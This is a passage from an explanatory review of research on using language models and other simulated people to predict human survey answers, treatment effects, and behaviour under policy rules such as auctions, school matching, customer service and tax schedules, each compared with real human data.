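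Later twins, built from people's answers to a long questionnaire, did less well. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), they were about 75 percent accurate, no better than personas with only demographic details. Their answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they were modelled on, and they were weaker on politics. Accuracy can be high even when the correlation is low. If most people rate a service 4 out of 5, twins that all answer 4 will usually be right or nearly right, but they won't help anyone find the people who are unhappy. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reported on another study in which twins did not reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on.

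The human surveys in these comparisons can be wrong too. Dimock (2026) warns in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that cheap polls open to anyone attract fake respondents, including automated ones, and that these particularly distort estimates for young people and Hispanic adults. The Pew Research Center estimates that someone with five AI accounts could hypothetically earn $30,000 a month by answering such polls. A researcher who checked a silicon sample against such a poll would partly be comparing one language model with another.

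### Differences between tasks and models

Most of these tests cover one type of question and a few models. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, put together 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries and tested 45 models on them. The questions range from opinions and personality to moral dilemmas, gambles and facts. For each one, the model predicts what share of people chose each answer, and the prediction receives a score:

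score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the human answers / distance of an even split from the human answers)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that always predicts an even split scores zero. Suppose that 80 percent of people answer yes to a question and 20 percent answer no. An even split is 30 points away from the truth. A model that predicts 62 percent is 18 points away, so it scores 40. (In practice, the benchmark uses the average distance of an even split over a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people really are evenly split.)

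The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so on average it closed about two-fifths of the gap between an even split and the human answers. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6, and most models scored less than 20. Ten scored below zero, meaning that they predicted the human answers less accurately than an even split would have.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Within a family, larger models usually scored higher, and scores across models closely tracked performance on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Letting a model reason for longer did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower (39.5) when it reasoned before answering. The models had the most trouble with groups defined by religion or ideology.

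Post-training helped on questions where most people agreed and hurt on questions where they were divided. Among larger models, the post-trained versions did better overall than the base models, which seems to contradict Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models worse at predicting people. But Hu and colleagues asked the post-trained models to state percentages, such as 30 percent for one answer and 70 percent for another, while Binz and colleagues scored the probability a model gave each person's response. A model can predict how a population is divided and still fail to simulate its members one at a time, like the one that gave the same outcome in all 200 calls. A good score on SimBench is therefore better evidence for using a model to forecast than for using it to populate a simulated town.

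### Treatment effects

The strongest evidence for silicon samples comes from experiments. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Typically, some participants read a message, others didn't, and both groups then answered the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 the messages, the questions and descriptions of hypothetical participants, and had it estimate the answers. The difference between the estimates with and without the message was the predicted treatment effect.

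*Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), an early account of the project, reports that the predictions covered 476 treatments and had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. They were about as accurate as human experts' forecasts. To check whether GPT-4 was remembering published results, the researchers tested it on studies that came out after its training and found it just as accurate. This check is harder to repeat with newer models, which were trained on more recent studies and can often search the web. Luke Hewitt, who worked on the project, suggests that researchers may need an archive of experiments that have never appeared online.

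Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports in his summary of the *Nature* paper that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. This often happens when two forecasters make different mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel out. A city that already asks its staff which leaflet will work best could gain from adding a model's forecast, even if the model is no better than the staff.

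But the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The correlation can still be high, because it depends on whether larger predictions go with larger effects, not on their overall size. The table shows by how many percentage points each of four letters about unpaid fines raises payment.

| Letter | Real effect | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
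| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Simulation A doubles every effect, yet its correlation with the real effects is 1. If a letter has to raise payment by 5 points to cover its cost, the city should send none of them, but Simulation A makes letters 3 and 4 look worthwhile. Simulation B doubles the effects too, and swaps the order of letters 3 and 4. Its correlation is still 0.80, but the city would choose the second-best letter and overestimate its effect.

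A correlation across many experiments can also make a model look better at choosing between similar options than it is. People's minds are easier to change on some topics, and a model that identified those topics would get a fairly high correlation even if it could not rank the messages within a single experiment. Bickley reports that GPT-4 was often good at ranking treatments, so this is unlikely to fully explain the correlation. But a designer should check the model's accuracy on sets of options that are as similar to each other as the ones being considered.

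The exaggeration varies in size, so a designer can't correct for it by halving every prediction. In Sreedhar and colleagues' public goods games, letting players see each other's contributions had about four times as large an effect in the simulation as among people. The size of the error may depend on the model, the topic and the kind of outcome.

GPT-4 predicted treatment effects somewhat better for white and Republican participants, but Pew's simulated surveys were especially inaccurate for Republicans. Both can be true because a model may misjudge how many Republicans support a policy and still predict fairly well how much a message would change their views.

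Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulations that produce realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. They simulated each of the 59,508 participants in an experiment in 62 countries that tried 11 ways of changing people's views and behaviour on climate change. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and environmental action, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Li and Ji compared three language models with two simple statistical models fitted to the human data.

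| | Average error per person | Average error in the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Simple statistical models | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models predicted individual answers nearly as well as the statistical models, but their errors about treatment effects were twice as large. Across countries, the two kinds of accuracy were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.10). Two further experiments, with more than 20,000 participants in total, also showed no consistent relationship.

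Making simulated answers more realistic could also make the predicted treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji looked for better prompts using only participants who had received no treatment, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. Giving the model examples of answers by similar people produced the most realistic answers with all three models, but it made the treatment effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, which had the model reason from a psychological theory about values and beliefs, cut the average error in treatment effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, but a researcher choosing prompts only by how realistic the answers were would not have consistently picked it.

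The three models were small and cheap, and the statistical models had the advantage of being fitted to the experiment's own data. Better language models might have smaller errors of both kinds. But a researcher would still need to check the treatment effects directly, because the realism of the answers was a poor guide to the accuracy of those effects.

### What people do

People's survey answers don't reliably predict their behaviour. Dimock explains that pollsters struggle to predict who will vote because people are bad at forecasting what they will do and tend to report what they would like to do. A model that reproduced these answers perfectly would reproduce the error too. If 80 percent of real people say they will vote and 60 percent do, a simulated sample in which 80 percent say they will vote matches the survey but overestimates turnout by 20 percentage points.

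Li and Ji's third outcome, environmental action, comes closest to testing this. In the original experiment, participants could have up to eight trees planted, one for each page of tedious number-checking they completed on a computer. The language models were off by about 41 to 43 points per person on this outcome, compared with 15 to 18 points on beliefs and policy support. Action was hard to predict with the statistical models too, so part of the problem is that people's behaviour in this task had little to do with what the researchers knew about them. These errors don't show whether the simulated people planted too many trees or too few.

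The simulated participants seem to have acted on their beliefs more than real people do. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and doing the boring work was only 0.11. In GPT-4o mini's simulation, it was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt, 0.49 with the examples and 0.75 with the psychological theory.

Li and Ji also rewrote some of the messages to weaken or reverse their arguments. The predicted effects on beliefs and policy support generally changed in the expected direction, but the predicted effects on action followed no consistent pattern. Telling the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes reduced the error for one message by 2 points, made almost no difference for another and increased the error for a third by 8 points. A general warning is therefore not enough, because the model also has to predict which messages get people to act.

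The evidence on shopping is weaker, because studies usually compare simulations with what people say they buy. In Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, another Verasight study, simulated consumers were off by an average of 19.8 points on brand awareness, use and demand. The simulation greatly overestimated heavy coffee drinking and purchases of particular brands. Nicole Meister, a Stanford researcher whose work Miller describes, suggests that tastes may be harder to infer than opinions because someone who likes war books may or may not like mysteries, whereas someone who dislikes self-driving cars probably distrusts other technology.

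The Senate test did use real behaviour, since election returns count actual votes. Voting even involves a little free-riding, because people who stay at home get the same senator as those who vote. But Verasight scored the margin between the parties, not turnout, and a voter gains nothing by choosing dishonestly. SimBench is further from real behaviour, since its decision questions ask people what they would do. The experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues collected mostly measured answers to survey questions, and participants gave up nothing by answering.

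Apart from the economic games, only the tree-planting task measured an outcome that clearly rewarded free-riding, because participants could skip the work and still share in any benefit to the climate. None of the outcomes gave people a reason to cheat. A good record on surveys and message experiments therefore helps little in judging whether simulated people will claim a grant they aren't entitled to or hide income from the tax office.

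Governments could fill this gap fairly cheaply. Many already audit random samples of tax returns or benefit claims to estimate how many are false. Before publishing its next results, an agency could give researchers the rules and a description of the claimants, ask them to simulate the rate of false claims, and compare their estimates with the auditors' findings. The comparison would be imperfect because auditors miss some cheating and can mistake errors for fraud. But the claimants would have had real money to gain by lying, and the unpublished results could not have been in the models' training data.

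## Do rules that work on simulated people work on real ones?

How well a simulation predicts survey answers may not show whether it will pick the right rule. A more direct check is to try the same rule on simulated and real people and compare the results. Researchers have done this with auctions, school places, customer service, climate spending, taxes and shared funds. Newer studies use language models as the simulated people, while older ones use smaller programs that learned by trial and error or by copying human players.

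### Auctions

Auctions suit this kind of test because theory specifies exactly what to bid, and economists have recorded for decades how people depart from it. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues had five models bid in seven kinds of auction. They told every simulated bidder to maximise its expected profit.

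Some of the auctions were first-price, where the winner pays their own bid, and some were second-price. Others were clock auctions, where the price rises in small steps and bidders drop out until one is left. The winner pays the price at which the last rival left, so the incentives are the same as in a second-price auction. Bidders can see when others drop out in an open clock auction but not in a closed one.

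The researchers measured the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. If theoretical bids average 20 and actual bids are off by 2 on average, the error is 10 percent. In their first-price auction, three bidders had values equally likely to be anything from 0 to 49. In theory, each should bid two-thirds of their value, so someone who values the item at 30 should bid 20.

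Human errors were harder to calculate, because the published experiments report averages and percentages instead of individual bids. Shah and colleagues fitted a simple model of bidders to each experiment's figures and used it to generate artificial bids. The people in their comparison are therefore also simulated, though based on real behaviour. The researchers varied the model's settings to find a plausible range for each human figure.

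The table shows the average errors, in percent, for the five formats in which bidders knew what the item was worth to them. In three of the formats, the bidders' values were related, so a high value for one made high values for the others more likely. A dash means the model made fewer than 30 usable bids.

| Format | People | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5-mini |
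|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8 | 24.1 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 38.2 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 53.1 | 1.4 |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | – | 0.5 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price | 5.6 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 54.9 | 0.2 |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | 5.7 | 0.8 | – | – | – |

Shah and colleagues asked whether these errors had the same size and direction in the models as in people, and whether the same formats produced larger ones. No model's error sizes were within the plausible human range in more than two of the five formats.

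Most models also erred in the opposite direction from people. The best strategy in a second-price auction is to bid your true value, but in the main human experiment, 67 percent of bids were above the bidder's value, 27 percent were equal to it and 6 percent were below. Among GPT-4o's bids that were off by more than 2 percent, 81 percent were too low. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku usually bid too much, as people do. A seller who relied on GPT-4o to simulate bidders would probably underestimate what a second-price auction would earn.

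The three larger models that don't reason at length before answering did much better at ordering the formats. Like people, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made bigger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. They also bid more accurately with a clock than with sealed bids, wherever there were enough bids to compare. The researchers summarised the agreement for GPT-4o with a rank correlation, which compares every possible pair of formats:

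rank correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60

Both mismatches involve the closed clock. One of them barely counts, because people's errors were almost equal in the closed clock (5.8 percent) and the ordinary second-price auction (5.6 percent).

With only five formats, however, a random ordering would produce a correlation of 0.60 or higher about 12 percent of the time. Shah and colleagues' margin of error covers noise in the bids and uncertainty about the human figures, but not the small number of formats. Claude and Gemini each scored 0.67 on four formats, which adds some support, but the models learned from similar text, so their results are not independent.

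GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, had a correlation of −0.33, but this number means very little because the model bid almost perfectly in all three sealed formats, so their ranking depends on differences of about one percentage point. In the clock auctions, GPT-5-mini explained the best strategy but didn't carry out the bidding steps. Llama-3-8B made plenty of errors, but it put the three sealed formats in exactly the wrong order, with a correlation of −1.

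In the remaining two formats, the item was worth the same to every bidder, but each had only a rough estimate of its value. The winner tends to be whoever overestimated most, and so often loses money, which is the original winner's curse. The curse affects people more in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and the same was true of all five models, including GPT-5-mini.

Shah and colleagues then used the models as a designer might, to test a change to an auction's instructions. Earlier experiments had shown that people bid more truthfully in a sealed second-price auction if the instructions describe it as a clock auction. The same change reduced GPT-4o's average error from 11.8 to 6.2 percent and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1 percent, but raised Gemini's from 5.0 to 9.3 percent. The researchers point out that Gemini was already bidding close to its true values and had little room to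 improve, but that doesn't explain why its error nearly doubled.

They also simulated an online marketplace like eBay, where many bidders wait until the last moment because the auction closes at a fixed time. Early Amazon auctions stayed open longer if a late bid arrived, and had far fewer last-minute bids. With GPT-4o playing the bidders, the winner's decisive bid came in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed close and 2 of 30 that could be extended. This matches the difference between eBay and Amazon, although GPT-4o's training data may have described it, since last-minute bidding on eBay is well known.

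Shah and colleagues recommend using several models to screen designs and then using people to test the designs that pass. All the GPT-4o experiments cost less than $400, compared with about $15,000 for a similar study with people. But the paper's ranking shows which auctions people find hard, and a seller usually wants to know which one earns the most. Two auctions with average errors of 9 percent would tie in the ranking even if people overbid in one and underbid in the other.

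Auctions also leave little room for goodwill, because nobody expects bidders to be generous and the simulated ones were told to maximise profit. The results therefore show whether models make the same mistakes as people, but not whether they are too nice.

### School places

In another experiment, simulated and real people disagreed about which rule was better. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested several procedures for assigning students to schools, children to nurseries and workers to jobs. Versions of GPT and Gemini played five applicants, who ranked five places with one opening each.

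One of the procedures was deferred acceptance, in which every student starts by applying to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they may displace someone the school was keeping. No place is final until the applications stop, so a student gains nothing by ranking a safe school first.

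Deferred acceptance can be wasteful. A school sometimes rejects Ben to keep a place for Mia, then rejects Mia as well when a stronger applicant arrives. An efficiency-adjusted version finds such cases, removes the school from Mia's list and runs the procedure again, so that her failed application no longer harms Ben. However, this version occasionally lets students do better by misreporting their preferences.

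In theory, then, people should be more honest under ordinary deferred acceptance than under the adjusted version, but Cerrone and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment. Hoshino and colleagues compared those results with their own for the same two sets of preferences.

| | Real people who ranked truthfully | Models that ranked truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | about 55% | 95% |
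| Efficiency-adjusted version | about 70% | 87% |

A city that relied on the models to get honest rankings would choose the ordinary version, but real families would give more honest rankings under the adjusted one. The simulation overestimated honesty by about 40 points under the ordinary version and 17 under the adjusted one. That 23-point difference exceeded the adjusted version's true advantage of 15 points, so the ordinary version looked better in the simulation.

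However, the models often misreported under the old Boston procedure, where ranking a safe school first can help, and those that did often got a better place as a result, so they were not being nice. Under deferred acceptance, misreporting can't help people and may hurt them. The models made this mistake less often than people did, and some named the procedure and its best strategy in their reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither. Simulated people can therefore be too honest because they understand the rules too well, and making them less kind in post-training would not help.

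This comparison has limits. Hoshino and colleagues were studying how AI systems behave when they act on people's behalf, so they didn't ask the models to imitate ordinary applicants. The human figures come from a separate experiment, and a city would care about more than honesty. But an error like this reversal could lead a designer to choose the wrong rule.

### Customer service

Companies often test an AI customer service agent by having a language model play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked this practice by comparing 451 real people with 31 simulated users. Both groups received the same 165 tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench, such as changing an airline booking or returning an item to a shop, and dealt with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

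The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and it succeeded 77.8 percent of the time with the most helpful one, an overestimate of 14.2 percentage points. A company that relied on this simulation would expect a failure rate of 22.2 percent instead of 36.4 percent, or about three failures for every five that really occurred.

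The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people, and only 1 percent of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 percent for people. Simulated customers also tended to give all the relevant details at once. In one task, a real customer returning an air purifier gave a name and postcode and then needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three. In another task, when the agent looked up the wrong booking, the real customer repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else.

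Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated when the agent made mistakes. On a sample of 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people, and the agent's success rates moved further from its success rates with people.

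By contrast, the agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to talk or behave like people than it did with real customers. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because the models had difficulty following the task instructions. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A low success rate can therefore occur because the simulated customer is confused, and not only because it is demanding.

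Simulated users that sounded more human also did not necessarily produce results closer to those of real users. The researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success with simulated and real users in each group. With GPT-4o as the customer, the average gap was 9.6 percentage points, barely more than the 8.1 points between groups of real people. Yet GPT-4o's style was among the least human of the leading models. Li and Ji similarly found that, with climate messages, realistic answers were a poor guide to accurate treatment effects.

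The benchmark's measure of success also often disagrees with customers' judgments. The benchmark automatically checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state, but real customers considered the task successful in 71 percent of the cases that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of the cases that passed. Replacing the check with a model's opinion would not solve the problem, because GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings for human-likeness than the people who had dealt with it did.

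The study gives direct evidence that a system can work better on simulated people than on real ones, by a margin large enough to matter for policy. A benefits office that compared a chatbot's success rate with simulated people to its phone line's success rate with real people could replace the phone line with a less effective chatbot, just as the city replaced its phone calls with a less effective letter.

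But Zhou and colleagues ran the human study with only one agent, so they couldn't check whether the simulated customers would have picked the wrong one of two agents. If the simulation had overrated every agent by the same 14 points, a company choosing between them would still have chosen the best one. The cooperation they measured was also mostly clear and patient communication, and a simulated claimant could be more patient with a chatbot than a real one without being more honest about his income. The real participants were playing a role as well, and people who had actually lost a refund might have been even less patient.

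### Climate spending

*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, comes closer to the question of goodwill. It uses a game from *InvestESG* (Hou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), designed to study investment in preventing climate damage. Companies decide how much of their capital to spend on prevention, and investors decide which companies to fund. Prevention reduces the risk of disasters for every company, but only the company that spends bears the cost. If investors care only about returns, a company always earns more by not spending, although all the companies would be better off if they all spent.

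The workshop paper shortens the game to ten rounds, each representing a decade, with three companies and five investors. *Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) compares language models in these roles with programs that had learned by trial and error to maximise their own profit. It also includes a "social planner", a program that controls all the companies' capital and maximises their total profit.

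The profit-maximising companies spent little on prevention. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, a reasoning model, spent far more than those companies, and more than the planner too. So the models avoided the free-rider problem, but they also spent money that didn't pay for itself even for the companies as a group.

Two changes reduced the excess spending but didn't eliminate it. The first gave each company a table of the costs and likely benefits of different amounts, and the drop in spending suggests that some of the generosity came from bad arithmetic. The second removed every mention of climate from the prompt but kept the payoffs the same. Models may have learned from their training that spending on the climate is good, and a government simulating a climate policy can't easily leave climate out of the prompt.

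Letting the companies talk had a much larger effect. Spending fell significantly, and some companies openly proposed that nobody spend anything. Investors had been rewarding the companies that spent more than their rivals, so if all the companies agreed to spend less, none would lose funding. Another version gave the investors the same mix of motives as real investors in a survey, about half of whom saw no reason to favour sustainable companies. Companies also spent less in this version, and with GPT-4.1 they spent less than the profit-maximising programs.

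A government might conclude from the basic version that companies need no regulation because they will do more than enough voluntarily. But if it looked at the version with conversation, it might worry about collusion and want a legal minimum.

The paper concludes that the language models behaved more like people than the profit-maximising programs did, but the human evidence comes from one group of three people who played the game once. They spent generously, though another group might have played quite differently. They also couldn't talk to each other, so the experiment provides no human comparison for the collusion. Even a large sample of individuals might be the wrong comparison, since a company's spending on prevention depends on its directors, shareholders and competitors as well as on the decision-maker's generosity.

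### A tax schedule designed on selfish workers

Before language models were good enough to play people, researchers designed rules using simpler simulated players and tested them on real people. *The AI Economist* (2020) did this with income tax. Four simulated workers collected wood and stone, traded them and built houses, and learned by trial and error to maximise their own utility. Another program learned to set the taxes to maximise equality multiplied by total income.

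These workers had no goodwill for the simulation to exaggerate. They even found that they could lower their average tax rate by alternating between periods of high and low income. Sreedhar and colleagues' simulated students planned to cheat only after the researchers added a private room, but nobody had to build this form of tax avoidance into the simulation. The workers couldn't lie about their income, though, so the simulation could reveal tax avoidance but not evasion.

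In the simulation, the AI planner scored 16 percent higher than the next best option, a schedule from Saez's formula. The planner could change the rates ten times per game, but real people instead played under a fixed schedule, nicknamed "Camelback" for its shape. In simulation, Camelback had done about as well as the Saez schedule. Participants in the United States played in groups of four and received $5 plus a performance bonus of up to $10.

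The result carried over fairly well. With people, Camelback was again about as good as the Saez schedule at combining equality with output, and clearly better than no tax. It beat all the alternatives on a second measure, which gave more weight to poorer players. The researchers didn't retrain the tax model on human data, but they divided the income brackets by three because people produced less than the simulated workers.

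Unlike the simulated workers, people often blocked each other's path to wood and stone, and sometimes trapped each other in corners, even though this made the group poorer. The researchers think this was partly because they had removed trading from the human version, where it was too awkward to use. A simulation with entirely selfish people is therefore not always a worst case, since selfish workers have no reason to obstruct anyone unless they gain from it. The researchers also excluded 14 of the 125 games because output was very low. They mainly suspected bad connections or inactive players, but they may also have excluded some of the most obstructive games.

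### Rules designed on copies of human players

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used simulated players that had learned from people. They played a public goods game in which one player often started each round with more money than the other three. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6, and the rule determined how to divide the result.

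The researchers recorded people playing the game, then trained small neural networks to play and vote on rules as people did. An AI system searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of real people then played under that rule and a rival, and voted on which to use in a final round for money.

The AI's rule had three standard rivals. The first gave everyone an equal share, which allows free-riding. The second gave each player 1.6 times their own contribution, which removes the temptation to free-ride but keeps the rich player rich. The third paid players according to the fraction of their money they gave, so a player who gave 1 coin out of 2 received as much as one who gave 5 out of 10. The AI's rule was closest to the third, but it paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of what they had.

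It won 66.2 percent of the votes against the first rival, 60.8 percent against the second and 54.5 percent against the third. Before the vote, the simulated players had also correctly identified the third rival as the strongest.

Koster and colleagues then tested whether they had needed the human data. They designed another rule in the same way, but replaced the copies of people with players that had learned only to maximise their own earnings. Of the 736 participants in this experiment, 57.2 percent preferred the rule designed using the copies of people.

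The other rule failed in games where players started with unequal amounts of money. It paid out mostly to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. But real people in the richest player's position quickly stopped contributing, which left less money for everyone, including the players the rule favoured. When all the players started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well.

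*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) later tested a harder problem, in which four players shared a fund that could run out. In each round, the rule divided money from the fund among the players, who decided how much of it to return. The returned money grew, up to a limit, and the game could last 40 rounds.

When the rule always gave equal shares, people could keep everything and rely on the others. The fund usually collapsed, and all four players were still active at the end in only 5 percent of games. When the rule gave players money in proportion to what they had just returned, anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on. The fund often lasted, but none of these games ended with all four players still active.

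The researchers again trained copies of human players and had an AI system design a rule for them. The rule was more generous when the fund was full and cut off people who kept too much, usually only for a short time. With new human players, the rule produced about 150 percent more money for the group than the best standard rule, and less inequality. About 36 percent of the games lasted to the end with all four players active.

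The copies had closely predicted these results for both the standard rules and the new one. The match on the new rule is more impressive because the copies were trained on data from people who played under mixtures of equal and proportional sharing, none of which cut people off briefly and then let them back in.

### Did human data make the difference?

The 2022 experiment is the best evidence that human data helped, because the same process designed both competing rules and only the simulated players differed. The AI Economist suggests that human data isn't always necessary. Its tax schedule worked about as well with real people as a standard one did, although its simulated workers weren't trained on human data.

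These results may be consistent with each other. In the tax game, players mostly had to decide how much to work, and self-interest predicts that reasonably well. In the 2022 game, they also had to decide whether to keep contributing to a fund that rewarded others. A person who feels exploited may stop even if they earn less as a result, which a player that cares only about its earnings wouldn't do. The two rules did equally well when everybody started with the same amount, which fits this explanation. But the tax experiment was also an easier test, because Camelback only had to do about as well as a strong alternative.

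Koster and colleagues' copies were probably accurate because they had learned from decisions that people made for real money, in the same game, under many different rules. Language models have learned from people too, since people wrote most of their training text, but less relevant human data doesn't seem to be enough, as the four specially trained customers in Zhou and colleagues' study show.

This limits how far the success extends. The researchers needed several hundred human games to train the copies for the common fund, and the new players faced the same game on a similar screen. A city considering a new benefit has no records from several hundred cities that tried versions of it. The copies also can't read, so a designer couldn't use them to test a rule whose effect depends on how a letter explains it. Language models can respond to almost any rule written in plain English, but nobody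 has shown that they can predict behaviour under a new rule as accurately as these small networks did.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies had a designer who chose a rule because it worked best on people simulated by language models, then saw it fail with real people. Three of them come close. The 2022 experiment produced a rule that did well in simulation and badly with people, but its simulated players were not language models, and they were too selfish rather than too nice. Hoshino and colleagues found that language models and people ranked two rules in opposite orders, but nobody chose a rule based on the models' answers. Zhou and colleagues found that a system did worse with real people, but they tested only one system.

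The lack of documented failures is weak evidence that rules designed with simulated people are safe. A failure can show up only if someone tests the chosen rule on real people, and few researchers have. Failures may also be rare, either because designers who use these simulations are careful or because the simulations' errors seldom change which rule ranks best.

Researchers could test this with the common fund without running a new human experiment, because the human results already exist. They could have several language models play under equal sharing, proportional sharing and the AI's rule, and see which rule each model would lead a designer to choose. A model that almost always contributes, as GPT-4o did in Li and Shirado's public goods game, might keep the fund going under equal sharing, even though real groups usually ran out of money under that rule.

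## Can human data correct a simulation that is too nice?

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using human data to make simulations more trustworthy. In the heuristic approach, researchers change the prompt, the model or its training until the simulated people resemble real ones, then use them as substitutes. In statistical calibration, researchers leave the simulated people as they are, measure the simulation's errors on a sample of real people, and adjust the result to correct for those errors.

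Suppose a town is planning a voluntary flood fund. Simulated residents with $100 each contribute $62 on average, and the town suspects that real residents would contribute less. It could take the heuristic approach and look for a prompt or model that produces less generous residents, or it could use statistical calibration, keeping the generous residents and working out how much to subtract from the $62.

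### Making the simulated people more lifelike

The easiest change is to tell the model more about each person. Binz and colleagues found that such details barely improved predictions of individuals, even in developmental experiments, where age clearly affects behaviour. Digital twins do a little better. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, their answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with real people's answers, compared with 0.145 for simpler personas. A correlation of 0.2 is about as strong as the one between people's height and their intelligence. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models' predictions of people's personality scores were often close to the population average.

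The town doesn't need to know what each resident will do, so a simulation can be useful even if it predicts individuals poorly. Personal details can still help it match whole groups, as the life stories used by Moon and colleagues did for Democrats and Republicans.

Another option is to use a base model, which usually predicts people in repeated games better than a post-trained model does. Shapira and colleagues found that this advantage remained when they reworded the prompt. Across ten versions of the prompt in bargaining and negotiation games, the base model predicted better in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. When the prompt included a selfish persona, the base model still predicted better in 100 of 106.

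Base models are harder to use, however. When Shapira and colleagues removed the rigid format from their prompts, the base models rarely answered with one of the available decisions. They also predicted choices between gambles less well than post-trained models did, as they had with choices in one-round games. Nor are base models reliably less nice. In Liu and colleagues' games, they cooperated more than the post-trained models. A town that switched to a base model might end up with even more generous simulated residents.

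Researchers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further, on records of what people chose. The best-known result is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Its training data came from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's behavior on new tasks better than the original model did (d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). That gain is at least twice the average decline in prediction from ordinary instruction or reasoning training, so post-training can make a model more human-like if it trains the model to match what people actually did.

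Centaur did worse when it had to produce a whole session by itself. In one task in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), the option that pays better changes partway through, and people learn to switch. In some runs Centaur never switched. The original Llama model was worse at predicting individual choices but came closer to the expected pattern. In a prediction test, the model is given the real person's earlier choices at every step. In a simulation, such as one that follows a taxpayer over many years, it is given only its own earlier choices, so one unrealistic choice can affect all the later ones.

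Smaller models can do much of what Centaur does, but only on familiar experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned 14 models on Centaur's training data. Some with 1 billion parameters or fewer predicted new participants in the experiments from that data as well as Centaur did. On 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 beat the best model without fine-tuning. This test was harder than Centaur's, because most of the small models had to beat a larger model, whereas Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with its own base model. But it is also closer to the town's problem, because the town could use the larger model instead.

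Two other projects tried to make simulations more lifelike, with mixed relevance to policy. *OdysSim* (2026) describes a small model trained to behave like people and tested on Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks, a kind of conversation absent from its training. The model scored 93.2 for how customers react to the agent, compared with 93.5 for real people and much lower scores for earlier specialised models. However, this score covers reactions such as annoyance with a chatbot, so it is not evidence that the model simulates honesty realistically.

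Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested models that return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. In a spending survey, several economic games and a labour-market experiment, the best of these reproduced the variation between people more closely than language models did. But in the games they were worse than language models at identifying the most common human choice. In the town, they might make gifts vary realistically but get the typical gift wrong.

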